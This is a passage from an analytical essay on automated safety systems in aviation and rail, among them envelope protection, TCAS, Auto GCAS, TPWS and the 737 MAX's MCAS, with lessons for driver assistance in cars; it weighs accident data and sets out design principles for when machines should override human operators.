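| Airbus A320 family, before the neo | Fourth | 0.07 |

The newer version of the 737 has an accident rate 70% lower than the older one, though both belong to the same generation. Airbus-style envelope protection cannot explain the difference, because neither version has it. The A320 family, which does, did barely better than the newer 737. This comparison is somewhat unfair to Airbus, because the A320's record begins about ten years earlier, when flying was more dangerous. It still shows how much safety improved without envelope protection, the fourth generation's main innovation.

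Comparing the two generations of jets over the same years removes most of the effect of the era. In the last decade, third-generation jets had about 0.06 fatal loss-of-control accidents per million flights, and fourth-generation jets had none. At the third-generation rate, 150 million flights would have produced about nine such accidents, so chance is very unlikely to explain the difference.

However, losses of control account for only about 60% of the gap between 0.14 and 0.04, so the newer jets must have other advantages. Airbus counted three fatal accidents in 2025, all involving third-generation aircraft, and envelope protection would probably not have prevented any of them. One jet collided with an army helicopter, one left the runway and hit a ground vehicle, and one lost an engine from its wing. The last two were cargo aircraft more than 30 years old.

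Runway excursions, in which an aircraft runs off the side or end of the runway, give a rough idea of how large these other advantages are. Fatal excursions were 60% rarer in the fourth generation than in the third. Airbus sells a system that helps prevent overruns, but only 18% of the world's fleet has it, so it can hardly explain most of the difference. Suppose the 60% comes from younger aircraft, richer airlines and similar advantages, and that these reduce losses of control by the same proportion. The part left for envelope protection is then

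1 − (0.09 ÷ 0.40) = 0.78

or a fall of about 78% instead of 91%. The true figure could be higher, since electronic flight controls may themselves prevent some excursions, or lower, if the older jets fly in places where losses of control are especially likely. Either way, envelope protection probably deserves a large share of the credit for this one kind of accident.

The evidence on controlled flight into terrain is similar. Over 20 years, the share of flights in aircraft without route computers and terrain warnings fell from 32% to 1%, and the rate of these accidents fell by 94%. This is the drop we would expect if nearly all of them happened to aircraft without the equipment. But those aircraft were also the oldest, and over the same period airlines largely stopped using approaches without vertical guidance, which had contributed to such accidents.

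### Autopilots or protections?

Third- and fourth-generation jets both have autopilots and route computers, so those systems can't explain why crews lose control of the newer jets less often. The best-supported gain in airline safety therefore comes from a system that intervenes when the crew makes a mistake, as emergency intervention does in cars.

The improvement in terrain accidents is harder to attribute to a particular technology. The route computer and autopilot fly the aircraft, the map display shows the pilots where they are, and the terrain system warns them of danger. Airlines adopted these over roughly the same period, and Airbus's comparison groups them together. The Flight Deck Automation Working Group thought that autopilots, automatic throttles and route computers had contributed significantly to safety. But its examples of the aircraft technologies behind the low accident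 rate were collision avoidance, terrain warnings and envelope protection, all of which back up the pilots.

Nobody can measure the autopilot's own effect from these records, because there is no large group of modern airliners that crews fly entirely by hand. Most accidents happen during take-off, approach and landing, so an autopilot has few accidents to prevent during cruise. Lane centering likewise has few accidents to prevent on motorways.

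Automation has also contributed to fatal accidents, including one at Nagoya in Japan that helped prompt a study of how crews interact with it (FAA, 1996). The airline record shows that people can supervise reliable automation for many years with very few deaths, which is hard to reconcile with the strictest version of the general view. It does not show that supervising an autopilot is safer than flying by hand.

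### Airliner screens in light aircraft

In the 2000s, makers of light aircraft replaced dials with computer screens like those in airliners, an arrangement pilots call a glass cockpit. NTSB's *Safety Recommendation* (2010) describes a comparison between single-engine aircraft with the screens and aircraft of the same models without them, all built between 2002 and 2006. Investigators expected the screens to improve safety.

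The NTSB study found no significant improvement in safety from cockpit screens compared with dials. According to AeroSafety World's *InfoScan* (2010), it covered 5,516 aircraft with screens and 2,848 with dials, which had 266 accidents in total by the end of 2008. Aircraft with screens had fewer accidents per aircraft, but their accidents were about twice as likely to be fatal. *NTSB Glass Cockpit Safety Study Concludes Pilots Need More Training*, by the flight instructor Trescott, reports 1.03 fatal accidents per 100,000 flying hours with screens and 0.43 with dials in 2006 and 2007, the years for which investigators had data on flying hours. The rates for all accidents were about the same.

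Much of this difference may come from how people used the aircraft. Flight schools favoured aircraft with dials, which made short flights and had many of their accidents at low speed during take-off and landing. Owners flew aircraft with screens on longer trips and more often in cloud and poor visibility, where accidents are more often fatal. This selective use may have made the screens look more dangerous than they are, whereas in cars it can make driver assistance look safer than it is.

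It may not be the whole explanation, though. Aircraft with screens also had a higher accident rate within poor-visibility flying, even though the pilots in those accidents were more experienced and better qualified. All the fatal accident rates are based on small numbers. A later study of 20,000 light aircraft, described in Flying's *Glass Cockpits Provide No Safety Benefit, Study Says*, also found no fall in accidents. In that study, the newer aircraft had more accidents during take-offs and landings, the reverse of what the NTSB had found.

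The NTSB thought training was a large part of the problem. Airline pilots must qualify on each type of aircraft they fly, but light-aircraft pilots could switch from dials to screens without training on the specific equipment. Screens can fail in unfamiliar ways. On one flight in New Mexico, a blocked air tube that would have disabled a single dial on a conventional panel removed the airspeed, altitude and rate of climb from the screen. The pilot could see only that a computer had failed, not why or what to do about it.

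A glass cockpit mainly displays information, so these studies are weak evidence about automation that flies the aircraft. But they are some evidence against the idea that installing airline technology in any aircraft makes it as safe as an airliner.

### Skills and wandering thoughts

Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, tested 16 working airline pilots in a Boeing 747-400 simulator. Only two ever practised without the autopilot or the flight director, which shows the pilot what control movements to make. The pilots could still fly well by hand and were only a little rusty.

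The pilots had much more trouble with the thinking that manual flight requires. None had recently practised navigating by radio beacons alone, and when they had to, only one of the 16 completed the arrival, the approach and an abandoned landing without a significant error. Three descended below the minimum safe height for the approach. Later the researchers made every airspeed reading false. All but one pilot noticed the conflict and tried to cross-check, but 15 of the 16 still let the aircraft get close enough to a stall to set off the warning, and half set it off at least four times.

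Bainbridge expected experienced operators to lose their fine control, but these pilots kept it and lost track of the situation instead. The study can't show that automation was responsible, because it had no comparison group of pilots who had always flown by hand, and earlier research had found that mental skills fade faster than manual ones after any long break. The researchers also switched off the usual alerts for instrument failures and told the second pilot not to offer advice, so the results describe pilots without the backups that airlines give them.

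During the same sessions, the researchers asked the pilots about every two minutes what they were thinking about. The pilots reported thoughts unrelated to the flight 20% of the time on autopilot, 12% when they steered by hand with the flight director on, and 7% with both off. Pilots whose minds wandered more made more navigation errors and set off more stall warnings. This is consistent with the idea that inattentive supervision erodes skill, but with 16 pilots the evidence is only suggestive.

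In *Thoughts in Flight*, Casner and Schooler (2014) had 18 pilots fly an arrival into New York and compared two levels of automation, both fairly high. With more automation, pilots thought less about the immediate task (27% of the time instead of 50%) and more about the wider flight, for example by planning ahead (56% instead of 29%). Unrelated thoughts did not increase. These depended more on how well the flight was going, and took up 21% of the time when the aircraft was on target but 7% when it was about to miss an assigned altitude or speed.

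This partly supports the optimistic view, because pilots used some of their freed attention well and concentrated when they were in difficulty. But pilots can concentrate on trouble only if they have noticed it. In a later study by the same two researchers, described by UC Santa Barbara, pilots who had little to do but monitor reported unrelated thoughts up to half of the time and often missed events as a result.

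The Flight Deck Automation Working Group found similar problems in accident reports, incident reports and interviews. Pilots sometimes relied too much on automation, hesitated to intervene, or misunderstood which mode it was in. More than 60% of the accident reports the group reviewed identified an error in manual handling, in some cases just after the autopilot disconnected. Like investigations of car crashes, these reports don't cover flights on which automation prevented an accident. They also can't show whether pilots handled aircraft better before automation.

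### What pilots have that drivers lack

Airline pilots train for a specific aircraft and regularly return to the simulator to practise failures they may never meet in service, whereas a driver can buy a car with lane centering and use it the same day. Training has limits, as the false airspeed readings showed. Pilots who said they practised puzzling failures did no better than the others, perhaps because they had rehearsed only a few familiar ones.

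An airliner also has a second pilot. One pilot flies or manages the autopilot while the other is assigned to monitor. Both can miss the same failure, because they look at similar instruments and can become absorbed in the same problem, as the Eastern Airlines crew did with their landing gear light. But the second pilot can help even when nothing is wrong. Casner and Schooler cite an experiment in which brief, routine talk about where the aircraft was and where it was going restored the awareness that pilots had lost by using automated navigation.

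Procedures turn some of this monitoring into specific tasks. Crews check each other's entries in the route computer, confirm that a new course matches the chart, and use written checklists for most failures. They don't always follow these procedures, but drivers have almost nothing comparable and are just told to keep watching.

Pilots supervising automation also have more to do than drivers supervising it on a quiet motorway. The working group used records of normal flights in which only one in ten went as the crew had originally programmed it, and bad weather was a concern on almost 60%. Pilots regularly have to change the plan, which keeps them involved and gives them practice at taking over some of the work.

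Finally, pilots usually have more time to react than drivers do. An aircraft descending at 2,000 feet a minute takes 30 seconds to lose 1,000 feet, far longer than a driver has when the car fails to brake for a stopped lorry. Pilots have less time near the ground, which is one reason approach and landing are so demanding.

In most of these respects, drivers are closer to the light-aircraft pilots in the NTSB study than to an airline crew. They usually have only general training, nobody beside them is assigned to monitor, and the equipment differs between models. They also have less time to react than either group of pilots.

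## Systems that override human error in aircraft and trains

Aircraft and trains had emergency intervention long before most cars did. Some of their systems only warn the operator, while others take over the controls.

| System | Trigger | Action | Can the person overrule it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terrain warning (aircraft) | The flight path leads towards high ground | Tells the crew to pull up | Yes, by ignoring it |
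| Traffic collision avoidance system, TCAS (aircraft) | Another aircraft may be seconds from a collision | Orders the crew to climb or descend | Yes, by ignoring it |
| Flight envelope protection (aircraft) | The pilot's command would exceed a safe limit | Holds the aircraft at the limit | On some Boeings, by pushing harder; on Airbuses, not in normal operation |
| Auto GCAS (fighter jets) | The aircraft is about to hit the ground | Rolls upright and pulls up | Yes |
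| Automatic Warning System, AWS (British trains) | The signal ahead is not green | Sounds a horn, then brakes if the driver does not respond | Yes, by pressing a button |
| Train Protection and Warning System, TPWS (British trains) | The train passes a red signal or approaches it too fast | Brakes | Not while it is stopping the train |
| Automatic train protection, ATP (trains) | The train is going too fast to stop or slow down in time | Brakes | Usually only by switching it off |

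### Terrain warnings

The terrain warning systems that American airlines had to install in the 1970s used a radio altimeter, which measures the aircraft's height above the ground directly below. They therefore gave little notice of a steep mountain ahead. Modern systems compare the aircraft's position and path with a stored terrain map, so they can warn much earlier. A voice announces terrain ahead and then tells the crew to pull up, but the crew must fly the maneuver themselves.

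According to Airbus' *Accident Rates by Category & Generation*, no fourth-generation jet in the last decade flew into the ground in an accident that killed anyone or destroyed the aircraft, though better navigation also helped.

A terrain warning is useless if the crew does not believe it. In May 2012, a Sukhoi Superjet on a demonstration flight hit Mount Salak in Indonesia, killing all 45 people on board. Indonesian investigators found that the first terrain warning sounded 38 seconds before impact. The captain assumed that the stored map was wrong and switched the system off. Simulations showed that the crew could have avoided the mountain by responding within 24 seconds of the first warning.

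Distrust of warnings can be reasonable even when false warnings are rare. Suppose that one flight in a million is heading for a mountain and gets a correct warning, and that one in 10,000 gets a false warning. There will be 100 false warnings for every correct one, so a pilot who assumes that a warning is false will be right 99% of the time. Engineers would have to cut false warnings to one in a million flights for half of all warnings to be correct.

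### TCAS and the Überlingen collision

TCAS gives crews an order to follow. It sends radio signals to the transponders of nearby aircraft and uses the replies to calculate their distance and closing speed. It then divides the distance by the closing speed to get the time left before a possible collision. Two jets closing at 900 knots are 7.5 nautical miles apart 30 seconds before they would collide.

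TCAS first announces the other aircraft. If the danger continues, it orders a climb or a descent, usually 15 to 35 seconds before a possible collision. If both aircraft have TCAS, their computers coordinate so that one orders a climb and the other a descent. This works only if both crews obey, or if one obeys and the other keeps flying level.

On 1 July 2002, a Russian Tupolev airliner and a DHL cargo jet were converging at the same height near Überlingen in southern Germany. The air traffic controller noticed late and told the Tupolev crew to descend. Seconds later, the Tupolev's onboard collision-avoidance system (TCAS) issued a command to climb, but the crew followed the controller. The cargo crew followed their own TCAS command to descend, and the planes collided, killing all 71 people on both aircraft.

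TCAS had ordered a safe pair of manoeuvres, but the controller did not know what they were, and the Tupolev crew had conflicting guidance about whether to follow the controller or TCAS. International rules now state clearly that a TCAS order takes priority over a controller's instruction. Later TCAS software is also better at reversing an order when the other aircraft is moving the wrong way, and on some newer Airbuses the autopilot can fly the manoeuvre.

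TCAS also does not issue escape instructions close to the ground, where a descent could be more dangerous than the other aircraft. In January 2025, an airliner approaching Washington collided with an army helicopter at about 300 feet, killing 67 people. TCAS had alerted the airliner's crew to traffic, but the aircraft were too low for it to issue an escape instruction.

### Limits on the pilot's commands

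With flight envelope protection, the pilot's controls send commands to computers, which keep the aircraft within certain limits. On an Airbus in normal operation, a pilot who sees a mountain ahead can pull the stick all the way back, and the computers will raise the nose as far as they can without stalling the wings. They also prevent extreme banks and turns that would overstress the aircraft. The Boeing 777 and 787 instead make the controls harder to move near the limits, but a pilot who pushes or pulls hard enough can exceed them.

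Airbus reports a 91% lower rate of fatal losses of control in fourth-generation jets. It also reports that losses of control, fatal or not, destroyed these jets 89% less often than third-generation ones. The figures don't show whether firm limits are better than Boeing's softer ones, because Airbus counts both designs as fourth-generation.

The protection depends on sensors. When ice blocked the airspeed probes of Air France Flight 447 over the Atlantic in 2009, the readings became unreliable, so the computers disconnected the autopilot and removed the stall protection. The crew then stalled the aircraft, and all 228 people on board died. It was right to design the computers not to act on bad readings, but the crew lost their backup when the flight became difficult, much as Bainbridge had warned.

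In 2014, flight computers wrongly pushed down the nose of a Lufthansa Airbus A321 near Bilbao. Ice had jammed two of the aircraft's three angle-of-attack sensors, which measure how steeply the wings meet the air. Because those two agreed, the computers discarded the correct reading from the third and calculated that the aircraft was close to stalling. The jet lost about 4,000 feet before the crew regained control, and they later switched off some of the computers that process air data. Having three sensors gave little protection because the same ice affected two of them.

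### Auto GCAS

The automatic ground collision avoidance system (Auto GCAS) intervenes more than the other systems, because it flies the aircraft. The US Air Force began using it on F-16 fighters in 2014. The abstract of *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System design, integration, & flight test* argues that warnings could not reduce crashes much further, and that another large reduction would require a system that takes control. A fighter pilot may be too busy to notice a warning, or may have lost consciousness in a hard turn.

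AFRL, the Air Force's research laboratory, describes a system that uses GPS and a digital terrain map. It works roughly as follows:

1. The computer locates the aircraft on the map and scans the terrain around its present and predicted path.
2. It repeatedly calculates the path the aircraft would follow if it began an emergency recovery now, by rolling upright and pulling up hard.
3. While that path clears the ground by a safe margin, the computer does nothing.
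4. When the margin is almost gone, it flies the recovery, then returns control to the pilot.

A system that takes control automatically can wait longer than one that warns a person, because it doesn't have to allow time for the person to react. Suppose a jet is diving at 900 km/h and an angle of 30 degrees, losing 125 metres of height every second. Pulling up at five times the force of gravity (5 g) takes about 210 metres, so an automatic system can wait until the jet is at that height plus a small margin. A warning that gives the pilot two seconds to react has to sound 250 metres higher, at about 460 metres. Pilots who often dive to 300 metres on purpose would hear that warning on every dive, but the automatic system would never interrupt them.

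Taking more control can therefore produce fewer false alarms. In Aviation Today (2018), a test pilot who worked on the system explains that by the time it acts, a conscious pilot who knew where the ground was would already have reacted. The narrow window also makes the engineering difficult. Suplisson (2015), in *Optimal Recovery Trajectories for Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance Systems (Auto GCAS)*, writes that the recovery has to be "aggressive and timely" because the aircraft manoeuvres sharply very close to the ground.

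The designers ranked avoiding the ground last among their requirements. The first is that the system must not put the aircraft in more danger than it was in already, and the next is that it must not impede the pilot. The FAA VAIL project's introduction to such systems explains that pilots switch off a system that keeps interfering, which leaves them unprotected. Needless pull-ups can also disorient them. A system built on this ranking has to let some crashes happen, for example when its position data is too uncertain to establish that a recovery would be safe.

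Auto GCAS works even when the pilot is unconscious, though pilots can override it. AFRL's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits it with saving 12 pilots and 11 aircraft since September 2014. An earlier count in Defence Blog was 10 pilots and 9 F-16s. These saves are more convincing than most claims of prevented crashes because the system acts only when a crash is seconds away, although a few of the pilots might still have pulled up in time.

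AFRL also states that flying into the ground accounts for 75% of F-16 fatalities and that Auto GCAS can prevent 98% of those crashes. If both figures are right, the system could prevent almost three quarters of F-16 fatalities. But the 98% describes what the system should be able to do, and a count of saves can't confirm it without the number of flights or of remaining crashes. According to Aviation Today, Boeing and Airbus had no plans in 2018 to put such a system in airliners soon. Airliners already fly into the ground very rarely, so an automatic pull-up would have few crashes to prevent but could go wrong on any of a great many flights.

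### The horn that drivers learned to cancel

The Nightly's *Bedford train crash* (2026) describes an older system on Britain's railways, the Automatic Warning System (AWS), which uses magnets on the track. A bell or chime sounds in the cab as the train approaches a green signal, and a horn sounds for any other signal. The driver must press a button to acknowledge the horn, and a visual indicator then stays on as a reminder. If the driver doesn't press the button quickly enough, the emergency brake comes on.

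AWS can stop a train whose driver has fallen asleep or collapsed, but it is much less effective when the driver is awake but not thinking about the signals. The same horn sounds for a red signal and for a yellow, which means prepare to stop. On a busy line, drivers hear the horn many times a day, nearly always for a yellow, and pressing the button to acknowledge it becomes a habit. A driver who presses it out of habit at a red also cancels the automatic braking.

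Britain's Rail Accident Investigation Branch (RAIB, 2008) found this pattern behind an incident at Didcot in August 2007, when a driver lost focus and cancelled two AWS warnings in quick succession without checking the signal ahead. In 1999, a driver at Ladbroke Grove in west London also cancelled the warning for a red signal before a collision that killed 31 people.

TPWS removes the driver's chance to cancel by habit. Radio loops on the track at a red signal make a passing train brake. Another pair of loops before the signal catches trains approaching too fast by measuring how long they take to travel between the loops. *The Strategy for the Train Protection and Warning System (TPWS)* (Train Protection Strategy Group, 2015) explains that TPWS was a cheaper substitute for full automatic train protection, which British Rail had decided in 1994 not to install across the network. After Ladbroke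 Grove, regulations sped up the work, and the railway finished installing TPWS in 2003. About 13,000 signals have it, or 42% of the total. Most of these protect junctions, where trains can cross paths.

Drivers can still defeat TPWS, though not as easily. At Purley Oaks in August 2006, a locomotive driver thought the green signal for the next track was his. TPWS stopped him, but he reset it and carried on without calling the signaller (RAIB, 2007). At Greenford in London, a train passed two red signals fitted with TPWS, which didn't stop it because the train's own TPWS equipment had switched itself off while the driver was preparing to leave Paddington. A flashing light in the cab showed the fault, but he drove the train anyway (RAIB, 2014).

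The industry assumes in its risk model that TPWS will fail to protect a train 2% of the time, including cases in which drivers reset it or wrongly leave it off. The equipment is available about 99.98% of the time, so people probably cause more of the failures than broken parts do.

### Stopping distances and the Elstow collision

In June 2026, a train from Corby hit the back of a stationary train near Elstow, south of Bedford, killing the Corby train's driver and injuring more than 160 people. According to Railnews' *Bedford crash train had passed red signal* (2026), the stationary train had stopped because a fault in its Automatic Warning System (AWS) applied the brakes. The signal behind it correctly turned red, but the Corby train passed it.

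Black Cat Radio's *RAIB issues interim report into the train crash near Elstow* gives enough detail to work out what an automatic brake could have done. The Corby train passed the red signal at about 58 mph and kept accelerating. The driver braked at 76 mph, around 10 seconds before the collision, and the train was still travelling at about 50 mph at impact.

A train travelling at speed *v* and slowing at a constant rate *a* needs a distance of

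*d* = *v*² ÷ 2*a*

TPWS engineers assume that a train can slow at 12% of the acceleration due to gravity, or 1.18 metres per second every second. At 58 mph, or 25.9 metres per second, the distance is

25.9² ÷ (2 × 1.18) = about 285 metres

The stationary train was much further from the signal than that. The Corby train covered about 280 metres while braking, and even at a very high rate it would have needed about 240 metres to accelerate from 58 to 76 mph. The collision therefore happened at least 520 metres beyond the signal. An automatic brake at the signal would have stopped the train more than 200 metres before the point of collision, minus perhaps 50 metres travelled while the brakes took hold.

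The recorded speeds show no sign that TPWS applied the brakes. The red signal protected a train ahead on the same track, and most signals that only do this don't have TPWS. AWS didn't stop the train either, so unless the equipment had failed, the driver must have cancelled its warning. The RAIB has not yet explained why the train passed the signal.

### Braking curves

TPWS checks a train only at particular places. It is also not effective above 75 mph, as Railnews (2026) notes. Automatic train protection (ATP) checks continuously. A computer on the train knows how far away the next red signal or speed restriction is and calculates the highest speed from which the train could still stop or slow down in time. For a stop, this is the same formula rearranged:

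*v* = √(2 × *a* × *d*)

Plotting this speed against distance gives the braking curve. For a deceleration of 12% of gravity, the limit is about 109 mph at 1,000 metres from the stopping point, 77 mph at 500 metres and 34 mph at 100 metres. If the train exceeds the limit, the computer warns the driver and then applies the brakes. Real curves set lower limits to allow for slopes, the train's weight and the time its brakes take to work. With ATP, the Corby train would have braked before the red signal instead of after it.

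Britain is gradually replacing TPWS with the European Train Control System (ETCS), which works in this way. The American equivalent, positive train control (PTC), combines GPS, radio and a map of the track. A loaded freight train can need more than a mile to stop, so PTC has to act long before the crew would see an obstacle. Congress required PTC in 2008, after a driver who had been texting passed a red signal at Chatsworth, California, causing a collision that killed 25 people. Railways finished installing it on the required 57,500 or so miles of route at the end of 2020.

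By then, the NTSB had counted more than 150 accidents since 1969 that PTC could have prevented, which together killed more than 300 people. One was the 2015 derailment in Philadelphia, in which an Amtrak train entered a 50 mph curve at 106 mph and eight people died. Measuring how many accidents PTC actually prevents requires comparing accident rates before and after 2020.

A braking curve is reliable only if the assumptions behind it are correct. The train at Didcot in 2007 stopped in a position that blocked a junction, partly because its brakes were weaker than the TPWS design at that signal assumed. In October 2024, two trains collided at Talerddig in Wales, on a line with ETCS, and one passenger died. MyNewtown's *Speed and lack of rail adhesion blamed on fatal rail accident* (2026) summarises the RAIB's findings: the rails were slippery, the equipment that drops sand to improve grip was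 not working, and the train was approaching a passing loop too fast for the conditions. If slippery rails let a train slow at only 3% of gravity instead of 12%, it needs four times the distance to stop, and a computer cannot shorten that distance once the brakes are on.

### Has TPWS saved lives?

Andrew Evans (2020), in *Fatal Train Accidents on Britain's Main Line Railways*, listed every fatal collision, derailment and overrun since 1967 and judged whether automatic train protection would have prevented it. Most of the accidents it would have prevented involved trains that passed red signals. The table groups his counts into three periods, with rates per billion train-kilometres in brackets.

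| Period | ATP would have prevented | ATP would not have prevented |
|---|---|---|
| 1967–1986 | 24 (2.8) | 36 (4.2) |
| 1987–2001 | 8 (1.2) | 11 (1.6) |
| 2002–2019 | 0 (0) | 2 (0.2) |

At the 1987–2001 rate, Britain would have had about 12 accidents between 2002 and 2019 that ATP could have prevented. It had none, but TPWS doesn't explain the whole drop. Accidents that ATP could not have prevented, such as those caused by broken rails, also fell, by 88%. If the same general causes had cut preventable accidents by the same proportion, the expected number would have been about 1.5, with about a 23% chance of none. Also, the last preventable accident, at Ladbroke Grove, happened in 1999, before most signals had TPWS.

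For 2003, Evans estimated an average of 4.1 deaths a year in these accidents without TPWS and 2.5 with it, a fall of 39%. He called TPWS a major contributor to the longer decline, "though far from the only" one. The Train Protection Strategy Group also credits an industry-wide campaign on red signals and the withdrawal of old carriages.

Railways can also measure whether drivers become careless when a machine backs them up, which is very hard to do with cars. TPWS usually acts after a train has passed a red signal, so the number of red signals passed is a fairly direct measure of drivers' mistakes. In the ten years to the end of 2014, the rate fell from 1.10 to 0.82 per million train-miles. The campaign on red signals may have hidden some loss of care, but there was no increase in mistakes large enough to cancel the benefit of TPWS.

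The yearly total fell to its lowest point, 238, in September 2012, then rose to 291 by the end of 2014. The estimated risk from these incidents, which depends on how close each train came to a collision and how bad the collision would have been, was about half its 2006 level in 2009 and slightly higher in 2014.

By 2015, the industry estimated that removing the remaining risk was worth only about £2.4 million a year. That helps explain why it did not plan to fit TPWS to every signal that protects trains from each other on the same track. Evans lists eight fatal accidents at such signals between 1967 and 2019, the last in 1984. Elstow was apparently the first since then.

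### The Boeing 737 MAX

The strongest evidence against automatic intervention comes from MCAS, the software behind two Boeing 737 MAX crashes. The MAX's engines were larger and further forward than those on earlier 737s, and they tended to push the nose up when the aircraft was already flying at a steep angle to the air. Boeing added MCAS to counter this. If an angle-of-attack sensor gave a high reading while the pilot was flying by hand with the flaps up, MCAS moved the horizontal tail surface to push the nose down. It did nothing in normal flight, and most pilots did not know it existed.

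Each MAX had two of these sensors, but MCAS used only one at a time. On Lion Air Flight 610 in October 2018, a badly calibrated sensor read about 21 degrees too high. MCAS pushed the nose down, the captain used the switches on the control column to raise it, and a few seconds later MCAS pushed it down again. This happened more than 20 times before the aircraft hit the sea, killing 189 people. In March 2019, another false reading led to the crash of Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302, which killed 157.

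The pilots could overrule MCAS by switching off the motor that moved the tail. A different crew had done this on the same Lion Air jet the day before it crashed. But Boeing had left MCAS out of the pilots' manual. Pulling back on the control column stopped other unwanted tail movements on older 737s, but it did not stop MCAS. The false reading also set off several warnings unrelated to the tail. Boeing had assumed in its safety analysis that pilots would recognise the problem and respond within about four seconds. The Ethiopian crew switched the motor off, but the aircraft was flying so fast that they could not move the tail by hand. They switched the motor back on, and MCAS pushed the nose down again.

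After the Lion Air crash, the FAA estimated that the 737 MAX fleet could have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime if Boeing did not fix the MCAS software. MCAS guarded against a situation that airline pilots almost never meet, so it could prevent few crashes to offset those it might cause.

Boeing's redesigned MCAS, the system that automatically pushes the 737 MAX's nose down, compares both angle-of-attack sensors and stays off if they disagree by more than a few degrees. It acts only once each time the readings rise too high, and the pilot can always overcome it by pulling back on the column.

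### What makes an intervention safe

False interventions have to be rare compared with real emergencies, but how rare depends on the harm they do. A train that stops for no reason is usually safe because signals hold back the trains behind it. Railway engineers therefore design equipment to brake when it develops a fault. At Elstow, such a stop became dangerous only because another train passed a red signal. An aircraft can't stop in the air, and a needless dive near the ground may be fatal, so a system like Auto GCAS should do nothing in doubtful cases. Cars are in between, because braking for no reason is harmless on an empty street but dangerous on a motorway with a lorry close behind.

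An emergency system also needs sensors that don't all fail for the same reason. If each of two sensors gives a false reading on one flight in 100,000, and the failures are independent, both will do so on one flight in 10 billion. But ice can freeze both sensors, as it did on the Lufthansa flight, making a double failure far more likely. If two sensors disagree, the computer can detect that one is wrong but not which one, so the only safe response is for it to stop acting. A backup can usually stop safely because the pilot or driver is still in control, but a system that is steering a car needs someone ready to take over.

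Limiting a system's authority reduces the damage from errors that its sensors don't catch. The limit has to apply to the total effect, not just to each action. MCAS could move the tail by only 2.5 degrees at a time, but by acting repeatedly it could push the nose down further than the pilots could pull it up. Envelope protection normally only restricts the pilot's commands, but on an A321 near Bilbao it issued a command of its own when its readings were wrong.

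The hardest part to design is the control that lets a person overrule the machine. The AWS button is so easy to press that train drivers cancel warnings without thinking, whereas the MAX crews had to find the right switches during an emergency that nobody had explained to them. A better control takes deliberate effort but uses a movement the person would make anyway, such as pulling hard on the column of a Boeing 777. Similarly, in many cars with automatic emergency braking (AEB), the driver can cancel the braking by pressing hard on the accelerator.
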